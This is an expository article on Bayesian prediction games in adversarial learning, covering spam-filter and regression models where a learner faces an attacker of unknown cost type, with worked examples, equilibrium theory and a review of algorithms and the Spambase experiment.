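# Bayesian prediction games with uncertain attacker types and payoffs

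## Learning to predict when the attacker's aims are unknown

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner, who builds a classifier, and an attacker, who alters data to get past it. The learner, also called the defender, may be an email provider with a spam filter or a bank with a fraud detector. The attacker is also called the adversary or the data generator. Most machine learning methods assume that a classifier will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. That assumption fails in a prediction game because the attacker observes the classifier, or guesses at it, and changes the data in response.

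Spam filtering is the standard example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers adapted to filters in practice. Filters using naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word in a message, worked well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When filter builders caught those tricks, spammers moved on to new ones. Learning methods that track gradual change in data do not solve the problem, because they treat the change as independent of the filter.

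Preparing for the next attack requires some estimate of what the attacker wants and how easily the attacker can change a message, but that estimate is often rough. A spammer selling pills may be able to reword an advertisement almost freely, while a fraudster imitating a bank's notice has to keep most of the wording. A filter that works well against one of them may do badly against the other.

### Two cost functions

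The learner chooses the parameters *w* of a classifier, and the attacker chooses *d*, an altered version of the original data *x*. Each has a cost function, and each cost depends on both choices. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, worked out a spam-filtering version in full. Their filter gives email *i* a score, *w·dᵢ*, which is a weighted sum of the email's features, and marks the email as spam when the score is positive. Write *yᵢ* = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email. If all *n* emails matter equally, the learner's cost L and the attacker's cost K are:

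L(w, d) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·dᵢ)) + (ρ/2) ‖w‖²

K(w, d) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(w·dᵢ)) + (τ/2n) Σ ‖dᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The first part of L grows when the filter gives spam a low score or legitimate email a high one. The second part penalises large weights, which keeps the filter from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The first part of K grows with the score of any email, because a sender gains nothing from a blocked message. The second part is the squared distance between the original and altered emails, multiplied by τ, so a high τ describes an attacker who loses a lot by changing emails. The attacker's best response to a filter *w* is the *d* that minimises K for that *w*, and the learner's best response to *d* is the *w* that minimises L.

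A game is zero-sum when one side's cost is exactly the other side's gain, so that K = −L. The learner's best choice is then the minimax filter, the one with the smallest cost under the most damaging possible *d*. Many early methods for robust classification rest on this assumption. The two formulas above do not satisfy it, because sender and recipient both want legitimate email to arrive, and tampering adds to the attacker's cost without reducing the learner's. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the example of a filter operator who wants few errors and a spammer who wants revenue, aims that conflict but are not opposites. A minimax filter therefore prepares for damage that no profit-seeking spammer would inflict. The paper also defends minimax for a learner who knows nothing about the opponent's goals, since it still gives the lowest guaranteed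 upper bound on the learner's cost.

### Acting at the same time, or committing first

When neither side sees the other's move before acting, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (*w\**, *d\**) in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. *Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) gives the filtering of outgoing mail as an example of this setting. A spammer who sends mail first and studies the filter afterwards risks losing the account, so the spammer has to guess how the filter behaves.

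An equilibrium strategy is safe for the learner only under certain conditions. If the attacker accepts a worse outcome for itself just to hurt the learner, the equilibrium filter can do worse than the minimax one. A game may also have several equilibria, and if the learner and the attacker play strategies from different ones, both may do arbitrarily badly.

In other settings the attacker can study the filter before responding. For example, when a security company releases a filter for home computers, spammers can probe it until the next release. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. The learner commits to *w*, the attacker sees it and chooses a best response, and the learner picks the *w* that minimizes its own loss given that response. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the learner in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner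 and Scheffer, 2011) prepares for the one that gives it the highest loss. A pair of choices that meets these conditions is a leader–follower equilibrium.

The order of moves changes the learner's calculation. Under simultaneous play the learner treats the attacker's data as fixed and looks for the best filter against them. A learner who commits first has to work out, for every filter it might release, how the data would shift. That removes the worry about several equilibria, but the computation is harder, and the assumption that the attacker sees the whole filter is usually pessimistic, since email providers do not publish theirs. (When the attacker moves first and the learner can inspect the new, unlabelled data before building the classifier, Brückner treated the task as a statistical problem of correcting for the difference between training and test data.)

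### Games in which the learner knows the attacker's costs

Dalvi and colleagues set up the first systematic version of such a game. Their attacker gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and incurs a loss for each feature it changes. For every message that naive Bayes would block, the attacker looks for the set of changes that would get it past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. The learner runs the same calculation to work out which spam messages the attacker would have turned into the innocent-looking message it sees. It then adds up their probabilities and uses the total to classify the message.

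One test of the idea used 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once a simulated spammer could add about 20 words to each message. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. The gain is large, but the simulated spammer's costs and strategy exactly matched the filter's assumptions.

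Dalvi and colleagues did not look for an equilibrium because they thought it too hard to compute and of little use against an opponent who does not play optimally. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer used cost functions of the kind shown above and gave conditions under which a prediction game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 paper replaced the theorem with a stricter one, which for the two formulas above guarantees a single equilibrium whenever ρτ ≥ 1, meaning that large filter weights and tampering must together be penalized heavily enough. In experiments, the algorithms still reached the same solution when the parameters missed this bound by a factor of up to four. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

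The leader–follower game followed in 2011. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old emails from four collections and tested them on later ones, comparing the methods period by period. Their best leader–follower filter was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the attacker, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It was significantly better than a method built for the worst case in 30 comparisons and worse in 18, and better than the Nash filter in 16 and worse in 14. So modelling a self-interested attacker helped, while the order of moves made little difference on these data. However, the emails were historical, so their senders had adapted to the filters of the day and could not react to the ones being tested.

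All these games assume that the learner knows the attacker's cost function. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this is unlikely in practice, but argued that each side can usually make a rough guess, and left incomplete information to future work. Brückner and colleagues listed full knowledge of both cost functions among the conditions under which playing the equilibrium is rational. In their experiments, however, they did not know the attacker's τ, so they tried a grid of values for τ and ρ on a batch of newer emails and used the values that fit best.

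A learner that assumes the wrong value for the attacker's cost parameter, τ, prepares for a different attack from the one it will face. In the 2011 experiments, the model predicted about 32 added or deleted words per spam email when τ was 4, and fewer than two when τ was 1,024.

At the end of the 2012 thesis, Brückner suggested an extension to "Bayesian prediction games", in which the unknown is the form of the future data rather than the attacker's costs. The tool for handling both kinds of uncertainty had existed since the 1960s.

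### Unknown costs as types

When the learner doesn't know the attacker's costs, its choice depends on what it believes about them. The attacker's choice depends on what it believes the learner believes, and so on, seemingly without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to avoid this infinite regress.

Harsanyi imagined a lottery before the game that draws a type for each player, meaning one possible version of that player with its own costs and information. Each player sees its own type but not the other's, and both know the probabilities of the draw, which are called the prior. This replaces uncertainty about the rules of the game with uncertainty about a random draw, which game theory could already handle. Harsanyi also offered a second reading, in which each player comes at random from a population of different individuals.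 This reading suits spam well because a provider receives mail from many senders with different aims. Earlier prediction games had merged these senders into a single player with a single cost function.

Suppose that only the attacker's costs are in doubt. Attacker type *t* has the cost function Kₜ and the prior probability p(t). A Bayesian Nash equilibrium then consists of one filter *w\** and a list of altered data sets *dₜ\**, one for each type, such that:

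- *w\** minimises Σ p(t) L(w, dₜ\*), the learner's expected cost over all types;
- for every type *t*, *dₜ\** minimises Kₜ(w\*, d), that type's own cost.

The learner faces only one type at a time but cannot tell which, so it must use a single filter against all of them. If one type has probability 1, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game without it. The construction does not depend on what the learner predicts, so it also applies to regression, where the prediction is a number instead of a class.

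The learner has to work out how each type of attacker would respond, then average the resulting losses. This is different from preparing for an average attacker. If half of all spammers rewrite every blocked message and the other half never rewrite any, a filter designed for a spammer who rewrites half of them doesn't fit any actual spammer.

The learner needs a prior over the attacker's possible aims. In Harsanyi's basic model, the attacker must know the same prior, because its choice depends on the filter it expects the learner to use.

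### Three ways to choose a filter

A learner that has no prior, or does not trust its prior, can choose by another rule. A small invented example shows how much the rules can differ. The learner must commit to one of three filters and may face an attacker of type A or type B. The first two columns of numbers give the learner's loss after each type makes its best response to the filter.

| Filter | Loss against A | Loss against B | Average loss (80% A, 20% B) | Worst loss | Largest regret |
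|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | **3.6** | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 8 | **2** |

A learner who believes that 80% of attackers are of type A should choose filter 1, whose average loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. Filter 1 has the lowest average loss when the probability of type A is above two thirds, filter 3 when it is between 40% and two thirds, and filter 2 when it is below 40%. The learner's prior therefore only needs to be accurate enough to fall in the correct range.

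The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, only an uncertainty set, which is the list of attackers the learner considers possible (here A and B). It chooses filter 2, which never loses more than 6 against either type, while the other filters can lose 8 or 10. If the 80/20 prior is correct, filter 2 loses 2.4 more per round on average than filter 1. The rule is still less cautious than the minimax choice in a zero-sum game, because it assumes that A and B each pursue their own interests. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage might inflict a loss of more than 6 on filter 2.

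Regret is how much more the learner loses than if it had known the attacker's type and chosen the best filter. The best filter against A loses 2, and the best against B loses 6. Filter 1 has a regret of 0 if the attacker is A and 4 if it is B. Filter 2 has regrets of 4 and 0, and filter 3 has regrets of 1 and 2. A learner who wants to minimize the largest regret picks filter 3, although it is not the best filter against either type.

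## A regression game with a prior over the attacker's costs

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer, 2013) applied Harsanyi's idea to prediction. In Brückner and Scheffer's earlier games, the learner had full knowledge of the attacker's costs, but here it has only a prior over the parameters of the attacker's goal. The paper gives conditions under which exactly one Bayesian equilibrium exists, and experimentally compares the equilibrium strategy with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

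The learner's task is regression, so it predicts a number. Spam filtering still fits if spam is labeled 1 and legitimate email 0. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restated the model and extended it to other cost functions. The description below follows their version, and *d* again stands for the altered data.

### The costs and the prior

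The learner has *n* training examples. Example *i* has features *xᵢ* and a true label *yᵢ*, and the learner predicts *w·dᵢ* once the attacker has turned *xᵢ* into *dᵢ*. The two costs are:

L(w, d) = Σ vᵢ (w·dᵢ − yᵢ)² + ρ‖w‖²

K(w, d; c) = Σ cᵢ (w·dᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖dᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The learner's loss on each example is the squared distance between its prediction and the true label, weighted by *vᵢ*. As before, the regulariser ρ‖w‖² penalises large parameters.

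The attacker has a target *zᵢ* for each example, the prediction it wants the learner to make. Its cost function penalizes both missing the target and changing the data. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) uses the same attacker costs in a case where a wine producer rates wines from 0 to 10 from 11 measurements. A rival brand tampers with the measurements to lower the ratings, so its target is 0 for every wine.

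The weight *cᵢ* sets how much the attacker cares about its target compared with the effort of tampering. An attacker with *c* = 0 leaves the data alone, and one with a high *c* will change them a lot. (The parameter τ in the earlier spam game worked the other way round. Dividing K by *c* shows that 1/*c* plays the part of τ.)

As in the earlier spam game, the two sides' interests can align. If the attacker's target equals the true label, the attacker's changes bring the prediction closer to the truth, which benefits the learner.

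Only the attacker knows the weights *c* = (c₁, …, cₙ). The learner has a prior q(c) over them, and both sides know everything else, including the prior. Each possible *c* is a type in Harsanyi's sense. The attacker's strategy is therefore a rule d(c) for the data it would send under each possible *c*. In a Bayesian equilibrium, d(c) is each type's best response to *w\**, and *w\** minimises the learner's average loss over the prior with the rule held fixed.

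The prior covers the strength of the attacker's motive, but the learner is assumed to know the attacker's target. A wine producer unsure whether its rival wants ratings of 0 or 3 would need a larger set of types that vary in target as well as weight.

### The attacker's best response

K is a sum of separate terms for the separate examples, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. For a single example it has to minimise c(w·d − z)² + ‖d − x‖². Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives

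d = x − c(w·d − z) w.

The attacker therefore moves *x* only along the direction of *w*, since a change perpendicular to *w* would take effort without changing the prediction.

The altered data *d* still appear on both sides. Multiplying both sides by *w* and solving for the distance between the prediction and the target gives

w·d − z = (w·x − z) / (1 + c‖w‖²),

and putting this back into the first equation gives the best response:

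d = x − c(w·x − z) w / (1 + c‖w‖²).

The difference *w·x − z* is how far the prediction would be from the target if the attacker did nothing. When it is zero, the attacker has no reason to act. Otherwise, its sign determines whether the attacker pushes the prediction up or down. The factor *c* represents the attacker's motive, and a larger *c* produces a larger change. The denominator keeps the change too small to move the prediction all the way to the target, because the gain from each further step shrinks as the prediction gets closer, while the penalty for the step grows.

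The middle equation shows that the attack reduces the distance between the prediction and the target to a fraction 1/(1 + c‖w‖²) of its original value. With *c* = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, a fifth of the distance remains. As *c* grows without limit, the distance approaches zero, and the attacker's point approaches the point closest to *x* at which the prediction equals the target. The fraction also shrinks as the learner's weights grow, because the same change to the data then moves the prediction further.

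The formula also reduces what the learner has to know. Each altered example depends only on its own *cᵢ*, and the learner's loss is a sum over examples, so the equilibrium depends on the distribution of each *cᵢ* but not on correlations between them. The learner therefore reaches the same *w\** whether the data come from one sender or many unrelated senders, provided each *cᵢ* has the same distribution in both cases.

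Two simplifying assumptions make this formula possible. The first is that the attacker can change the features to any real numbers, whereas a spammer can't put a word into an email a negative number of times. The second is the squared cost, which penalises the attacker for overshooting the target. If the filter already gave a spam message a score below the target, the spammer's best response would be to raise the score. The logarithmic cost in the earlier spam game avoids this problem, but it gives no closed formula for the best response.

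### An example with one feature

Suppose there is one example with a single feature, *x* = 1, and the true label *y* = 1. The attacker's target is *z* = 0. The learner's weight *v* is 1 and its regulariser is 0.1w². The attacker's *c* is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so half the time the data arrive untouched and half the time someone tries to pull the prediction down to zero. The best response becomes

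d = 1 − cw²/(1 + cw²) = 1/(1 + cw²).

The type with *c* = 0 sends 1. The type with *c* = 4 sends 1/(1 + 4w²), which is less than 1 and falls as *w* rises.

The learner, for its part, takes the data as given and minimises the average of (wd − 1)² plus 0.1w². The solution is the average of *d* divided by the average of *d²* plus 0.1:

w = E[d] / (E[d²] + 0.1).

An equilibrium is a *w* that satisfies this equation when the data are the best responses to *w*. Scheffer's lecture slides, *Transfer Learning Adversarial Learning*, describe a simple way to look for one. The search starts from any move, finds the opponent's best response, then one's own best response to that, and repeats until nothing changes. A learner that ignores the attacker would choose *w* = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. Against 0.91, the type with *c* = 4 sends 0.23. The learner's best response to an even mix of 1 and 0.23 is 0.98, and after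 two more rounds *w* settles at about 0.97, the only equilibrium of the example.

At the equilibrium, the manipulating type sends about 0.21, and the learner predicts 0.20 instead of 1. For untouched data it predicts 0.97. The learner's average loss, including the regulariser, is about 0.41, and nearly all of the prediction error comes from the manipulating type. The learner has raised its weight a little above 0.91 to make up for the shrunken feature, but raising it much further would make it overshoot on the untouched data.

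### Replacing the prior by its mean

To save effort, a learner might assume a single attacker with the average weight, *c* = 2. Guo and colleagues used this shortcut as a baseline in their experiments and called it the Nash strategy. The learner then solves a game with one known attacker, who sends 1/(1 + 2w²). The equilibrium has *w* ≈ 1.42.

This learner uses a large weight because it expects the feature to arrive at about 0.20 every time, but no such attacker exists. When the data are untouched, the learner predicts 1.42 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.18, compared with almost none for the Bayesian learner. The manipulating type gains more from tampering when the weight is larger, so it shrinks the feature to 0.11, and the squared error against that type rises from 0.63 to 0.71. Including the higher penalty for a large weight, the average loss against the true mix is about 0.65, compared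 with 0.41 for the learner that used the whole prior.

Replacing the prior with its mean fails because the attacker's response is not linear in *c*. Raising *c* from 0 to 2 changes the data far more than raising it from 2 to 4. Against *w* = 0.97, the two real types send 0.60 on average, while an attacker with the average *c* would send 0.35. Reducing the prior to a single point also removes the variation in the data, which matters because squared loss increases with the variance of the predictions as well as with the error in their mean.

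### What changes if the learner commits first

Now suppose the learner publishes *w* before the attacker responds, as in the leader–follower games described earlier. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that influence the data they predict, describes moving first as an advantage.

In the example the learner puts the best response into its own loss and minimises the result:

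½(w − 1)² + ½(w/(1 + 4w²) − 1)² + 0.1w².

The minimum is at *w* ≈ 0.76, with a loss of about 0.38. A learner that ignores the attacker chooses 0.91. Moving at the same time as the attacker raises this to 0.97, because the learner compensates for tampering that it takes as given. A learner that commits first chooses the lower weight of 0.76, since it accounts for the fact that a smaller weight will lead to less tampering. Against 0.76, the manipulating type sends 0.30 instead of 0.21.

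In calculus terms, the simultaneous learner sets the average of ∂L/∂w to zero. The committed learner sets the average of

∂L/∂w + (∂L/∂d)(∂d/∂w)

to zero, where the second part measures how the attacker's reaction to *w* feeds back into the learner's loss. At the simultaneous equilibrium the first part is zero but the second is about 0.26. A learner able to commit would therefore lower its weight from there.

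Committing to a weight can't hurt the learner in this game if the attacker sees the weight. The learner could publish the equilibrium weight of 0.97, and the attacker, whose best response is unique, would send what it sends in the equilibrium. The best weight to commit to must therefore do at least as well for the learner as the equilibrium does.

However, the advantage depends on the attacker seeing the weight. The table gives the learner's average loss when the attacker responds to the weight actually in use, and when the attacker cannot see the weight and prepares for 0.97.

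| How the learner chose its weight | Weight | Loss if the attacker sees it | Loss if the attacker expects 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first | 0.76 | **0.383** | 0.441 |
| Ignoring the attacker | 0.91 | 0.398 | 0.415 |
| Simultaneous Bayesian equilibrium | 0.97 | 0.412 | **0.412** |
| Equilibrium with the mean, *c* = 2 | 1.42 | 0.648 | 0.538 |

If the attacker cannot see the weight, a learner that uses 0.76 gives up the compensation for tampering without reducing the tampering. If the attacker can see the weight, the simultaneous equilibrium does slightly worse than ignoring the attacker, because its weight is the best reply only if the data stay fixed, and the attacker changes the data in response to the weight. The mean-based weight does worst in both columns, so averaging the attackers is harmful here regardless of the order of play.

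In most work on this game since 2013, the learner commits first and knows the attacker's *c*. Naveiro and Ríos Insua trained their wine-rating system this way on two thirds of 4,898 white wines and let a simulated rival attack the remaining third. When *c* was close to zero, the system did no better than ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. As *c* rose, the error of ridge regression grew while that of the game-based system stayed almost constant. But the learner knew the rival's exact *c*, and the rival behaved exactly as the model assumes. Naveiro and Ríos Insua named games with unknown attacker parameters as a next step.

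### An equation that solves the other game

The difference between the two orders of play matters for the way Guo and colleagues propose to compute the Bayesian equilibrium. For an attacker with squared costs, they insert the best-response formula into the learner's expected loss and obtain a single minimisation problem, their equation (9). With a squared loss for the learner as well, it is:

minimise over *w*: E[ Σ vᵢ (w·dᵢ(w, c) − yᵢ)² ] + ρ‖w‖²

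Here dᵢ(w, c) is the attacker's best response to *w*, and the expectation is over the prior. The paper presents the solution as the Bayesian equilibrium. But *w* now appears in both the prediction and the attacker's response, and the minimisation varies both together, which is how a learner who commits first would choose *w*.

The same paper describes the players as choosing simultaneously, and its definition of equilibrium compares *w\** with other weights while holding the attacker's rule fixed. The solution of equation (9) generally does not satisfy this definition. In the one-feature example, the equation gives *w* ≈ 0.76, and the manipulating type responds with 0.30. If the data then stayed fixed, the learner would switch to a weight of about 1.01, which would cut its loss from 0.38 to 0.34.

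Papers on the version with a single known cost make the same substitution and correctly call the resulting minimum a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the same best response, with a parameter γ in place of 1/*c*, and substitutes it into the learner's loss. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same substitution, then uses a change of variables to turn the problem into fitting a linear model whose parameters must lie on a sphere, which it solves to the global optimum. The change of variables requires all examples to share one denominator, 1 + ‖w‖²/γ. A prior with several values of *c* produces several denominators, so the method does not carry over directly.

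The confusion is easy to make because the leader's solution is also a kind of Nash equilibrium. Naveiro and Ríos Insua call it one, which is correct for a game played in sequence, where the attacker's strategy specifies a response to every *w* the learner might publish. In the simultaneous game the attacker never sees *w*, so its strategy assigns data only to each value of *c*. The data must therefore stay fixed when the learner considers a different *w*, but in equation (9) they can change with *w*.

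The mistake does not affect Guo and colleagues' general theorems on the existence and uniqueness of the equilibrium, which start from the definition with simultaneous moves and do not use this equation. It does affect their spam experiments, which compare a solver for equation (9) with the 2013 method, an approximate fixed-point search. Any difference in error may arise partly because the two methods solve different games, rather than entirely because one is a better solver.

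## When a Bayesian equilibrium exists and how it is computed

A learner and an attacker who prepare for different equilibria can both do badly, so Brückner and colleagues included uniqueness among the conditions under which it is rational to play an equilibrium strategy.

Such a mismatch can happen in a small regression game. An email has one feature, *x* = 0, and the sender and the learner both want the prediction to be 1, so *y* = *z* = 1. The sender has *c* = 4, and the learner's cost is (*wd* − 1)² + 0.1*w*². The prediction is *wd*, the learner's weight times the feature the sender chooses, so it can be close to 1 when both numbers are positive or both are negative. Both *w* = 1.15, *d* = 0.73 and *w* = −1.15, *d* = −0.73 are equilibria, with a prediction of 0.84. But if the learner picks the positive weight and the sender the negative feature, the prediction is −0.84, and the squared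 error is 3.39 instead of 0.025. A third equilibrium, with both numbers at zero, has a squared error of 1.

The two nonzero equilibria disappear when the learner's penalty weight ρ is at least *c*. Since 1/*c* corresponds to τ, this is the same condition, ρτ ≥ 1, that guaranteed a single equilibrium in the spam game with known costs.

### An equilibrium as a variational inequality

Großhans and colleagues proved uniqueness for a Bayesian game with squared costs. To cover other costs, Guo and colleagues adapted a general result from Ui's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (2015). They assume that each side's cost is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in its own choice, and that the permitted choices form a closed convex set. The attacker's squared gradient must also have a finite average over the prior, which excludes priors with very heavy tails.

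Under these assumptions, a filter *w\** and a rule d\*(c) form a Bayesian equilibrium exactly when

E[(w − w\*) · ∇ᵥᵥL(w\*, d\*(c))] ≥ 0 for every permitted *w*,

(d − d\*(c)) · ∇ₔK(w\*, d\*(c); c) ≥ 0 for every permitted *d* and every type *c*.

Here ∇ᵥᵥL is the gradient of the learner's cost with respect to *w*, and ∇ₔK is the gradient of the attacker's cost with respect to *d*. Multiplying a gradient by a move gives the rate at which the cost changes as the player starts to make that move. The two lines therefore mean that neither player can lower its own cost with a small permitted move and, because the costs are convex, neither can do so with a large one. The gradient must be zero where a player can move in every direction, but it can be nonzero at the edge of the permitted set if every move that would lower the cost leads outside the set.

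Taking the average of the second line over the prior and adding it to the first gives a single condition, the variational inequality:

E[(w − w\*) · ∇ᵥᵥL + (d(c) − d\*(c)) · ∇ₔK] ≥ 0 for every permitted *w* and every permitted rule d(c).

The sum loses no information, because if one player had a profitable move, inserting it and leaving everything else at its equilibrium value would make the sum negative. Each gradient is taken with the other side's choice fixed, so the inequality describes simultaneous play, unlike equation (9) of the same paper.

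If the prior is continuous, the unknown rule d(c) has infinitely many values, and the theory has to work in a space of functions.

### Monotone games

Write β for a pair of strategies (*w*, d(c)) and T(β) for the corresponding pair of gradients. Let ⟨a, b⟩ be the dot product of two such pairs, averaged over the prior, and ‖β − β′‖ the distance it defines. The operator T is

- monotone if ⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≥ 0 for every two pairs β and β′;
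- strictly monotone if the same product is greater than 0 whenever β and β′ differ;
- strongly monotone if the product is at least λ‖β − β′‖² for some fixed λ > 0.

For a function of one variable, these conditions mean that it never falls, that it always rises, and that it rises with a slope of at least λ.

Guo and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if T is continuous and monotone and the set of permitted strategies is compact. If T is strictly monotone, exactly one equilibrium exists under the same conditions. Strong monotonicity also guarantees exactly one, even if the set is unbounded.

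To prove uniqueness, suppose that β₁ and β₂ are both equilibria. The inequality for β₁ must hold with β₂ as the alternative, and the inequality for β₂ must hold with β₁ as the alternative. Adding the two gives ⟨T(β₁) − T(β₂), β₁ − β₂⟩ ≤ 0, which under strict monotonicity is possible only if β₁ = β₂.

The existence theorem's compactness condition fails when the prior is continuous. Even if every feature has an upper and a lower limit, the set of all attacker rules is not compact, because a rule can jump between its limits ever more rapidly as *c* changes. Ui's version of the theorem requires only a bounded set, so it covers continuous priors. With a finite list of types, the problem does not arise, and existence doesn't require monotonicity. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, gives the standard result that compact, convex strategy sets and payoffs concave in each player's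 own strategy are enough.

Whether a game is monotone depends on how strongly each side's choice affects the other side's gradient. If *w* and *d* are single numbers, T is strictly monotone when, everywhere,

(∂²L/∂w∂d + ∂²K/∂w∂d)² < 4 (∂²L/∂w²)(∂²K/∂d²).

The right side measures how sharply each player's cost curves in that player's own choice, and the left side measures the cross effects. In a zero-sum game the cross effects cancel, which makes uniqueness easier to guarantee. In the email example with three equilibria, the players' interests coincide and the cross effects add together. At *w* = *d* = 0, the left side is 100 and the right side is 1.6.

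### From squared to logistic costs

The 2013 theorem covers squared costs. The newer theorems require only that the costs be smooth and convex, so they also cover the logistic loss, the logarithmic cost used in the earlier spam game. Guo and colleagues give an example in which both sides have logistic losses, the labels and targets are +1 or −1, and the filter weights and the data each lie within a ball of radius 1.

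They do not check whether T is monotone in that example, and the answer depends on *c*. Suppose there is one email with one feature, a true label of 1 and a target of −1, and the learner's weight *v* is 1. The inequality above then holds throughout the permitted range for *c* = 5 but fails near *w* = *d* = 1 for *c* = 6.

The failure at *c* = 6 depends on the units of the attacker's cost. Dividing K by *c* changes none of the attacker's choices, but it changes T and makes the one-email game strictly monotone for every positive *c*. Ui notes that a game has a unique equilibrium if any rescaled version with the same best responses has one. Brückner and colleagues included such scaling weights in their proof for known costs, but the operator used by Guo and colleagues has none.

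A game can have exactly one equilibrium even if no rescaling makes T monotone. The previous section's game with one feature is an example when *w* and *d* can be any real numbers. The theorems therefore give sufficient conditions only, and a game that fails the test may have one equilibrium or several.

### Fixed-point iteration and gradient steps

Bayesian equilibria are hard to compute in general. Guo and colleagues collect results showing that even deciding whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium without randomised choices is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In simultaneous auctions where bidders have private valuations, finding an approximate Bayesian equilibrium is NP-hard when the permitted error is small. Known exceptions include two-player zero-sum games with a finite prior, and games in which each player's cost depends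 only on its neighbours in a tree.

Strictly monotone games are easier because, from any point other than the equilibrium, both sides move closer to it if they each take a small enough step against their own gradient.

Großhans and colleagues instead used fixed-point iteration, which alternates best responses and solved the previous section's example. Guo and colleagues point out that this method is not guaranteed to converge. In that example, the method fails if the attacker is certain to have *c* = 4. Starting from *w* = 0.91, the learner's weight jumps to 1.51, returns to 0.90, and then settles into a cycle between about 0.89 and 1.52. Small gradient steps by both sides do reach the game's only equilibrium, at 1.21.

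Gradient steps can also fail to reach an equilibrium. If L = wd and K = −wd, the only equilibrium is w = d = 0, and T is monotone but not strictly so. A simultaneous step of size γ multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²), so the players' strategies spiral outwards.

The first algorithm that Guo and colleagues propose, projected reflected gradient with inertial extrapolation, corrects for such rotation by looking ahead. Each round has three steps:

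1. Extrapolate to the point 2βₜ − βₜ₋₁, where the players would be if they repeated their last move, and compute both gradients there.
2. Move each side against its gradient, and if the result is not permitted, replace it with the nearest permitted point.
3. Average the result with half of the previous point, giving the latter a weight of 1/t in round *t*.

The third step matters for continuous priors because, without it, the theory guarantees only that averages of the attacker's rule over *c* converge, while the rule itself might keep oscillating. Adding the step makes the average squared distance from the equilibrium go to zero. The proof requires a strictly monotone T, bounded strategy sets and gradients that do not change too abruptly, and it gives no rate of convergence. In practice, the learner would also have to approximate the expectation over the prior by sampling.

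### A finite list of types

If the prior contains only *k* types, the attacker's rule is a list of *k* altered data sets. With *m* features and *n* examples, the problem has *m* + *mnk* unknowns. For 100 features, 500 emails and ten types, that is 500,100 numbers, all but 100 of which describe the attacker's data.

In each step, the second algorithm draws one type at random according to the prior. It then updates the filter against that type's data, updates that type's data against the filter, and leaves the other types unchanged. The work per step is proportional to *nm*, however many types there are, whereas a full gradient step takes *k* times as much. Guo and colleagues prove that the expected squared error after *t* steps is of order 1/*t* if T is strongly monotone and the step size is γ₀/*t* with γ₀ > 1/(2λ).

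That condition on the step size is too weak. A type with probability *p* is updated in only a fraction *p* of the steps, but in the proof its error shrinks in every step. To get an error of order 1/*t*, γ₀ has to exceed 1/(2λp) for the rarest type. With ten equally likely types, the steps must be ten times as large as in the theorem, and larger steps add more random error. The whole computation therefore still takes longer when there are many types, even though each step remains quick.

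The other special case is an attacker with squared costs. For this case, Guo and colleagues solve the game in which the learner commits first by minimising equation (9). The function is not convex, so a gradient method may stop at a local minimum. They use Adam, a standard version of stochastic gradient descent, and draw fresh values of *c* from the prior for each step.

### The Spambase experiment

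The paper's experiment uses only this last method. Guo and colleagues left out their two algorithms with convergence guarantees because they thought a comparison with methods specialised to squared costs would be unfair.

The data came from Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 labelled emails. Most of its features record how often a particular word or character occurs, and others measure runs of capital letters. For each of ten random splits, Guo and colleagues drew a training set and a separate test set of 500 emails each. They computed an equilibrium on each set and tested the filter from the training set's equilibrium. To simulate attacks, they drew 500 values of the attacker's weights from the prior and altered the test emails according to the attacker's rule in the test set's equilibrium. The attacker therefore responded to a filter fitted to the test emails rather than to the filter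 being tested.

They compared four methods by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance between prediction and label:

- ridge regression, which ignores the attacker;
- the Nash strategy, which replaces the prior by its mean;
- the fixed-point method of 2013, run for 20 rounds with an approximate best response;
- the minimisation with Adam.

The priors were Gaussian, gamma and lognormal, with varying parameters. The Adam method had the lowest error, especially when the prior had a large mean or variance. Ridge regression and the Nash strategy did fairly well when the variance was low and badly when it was high.

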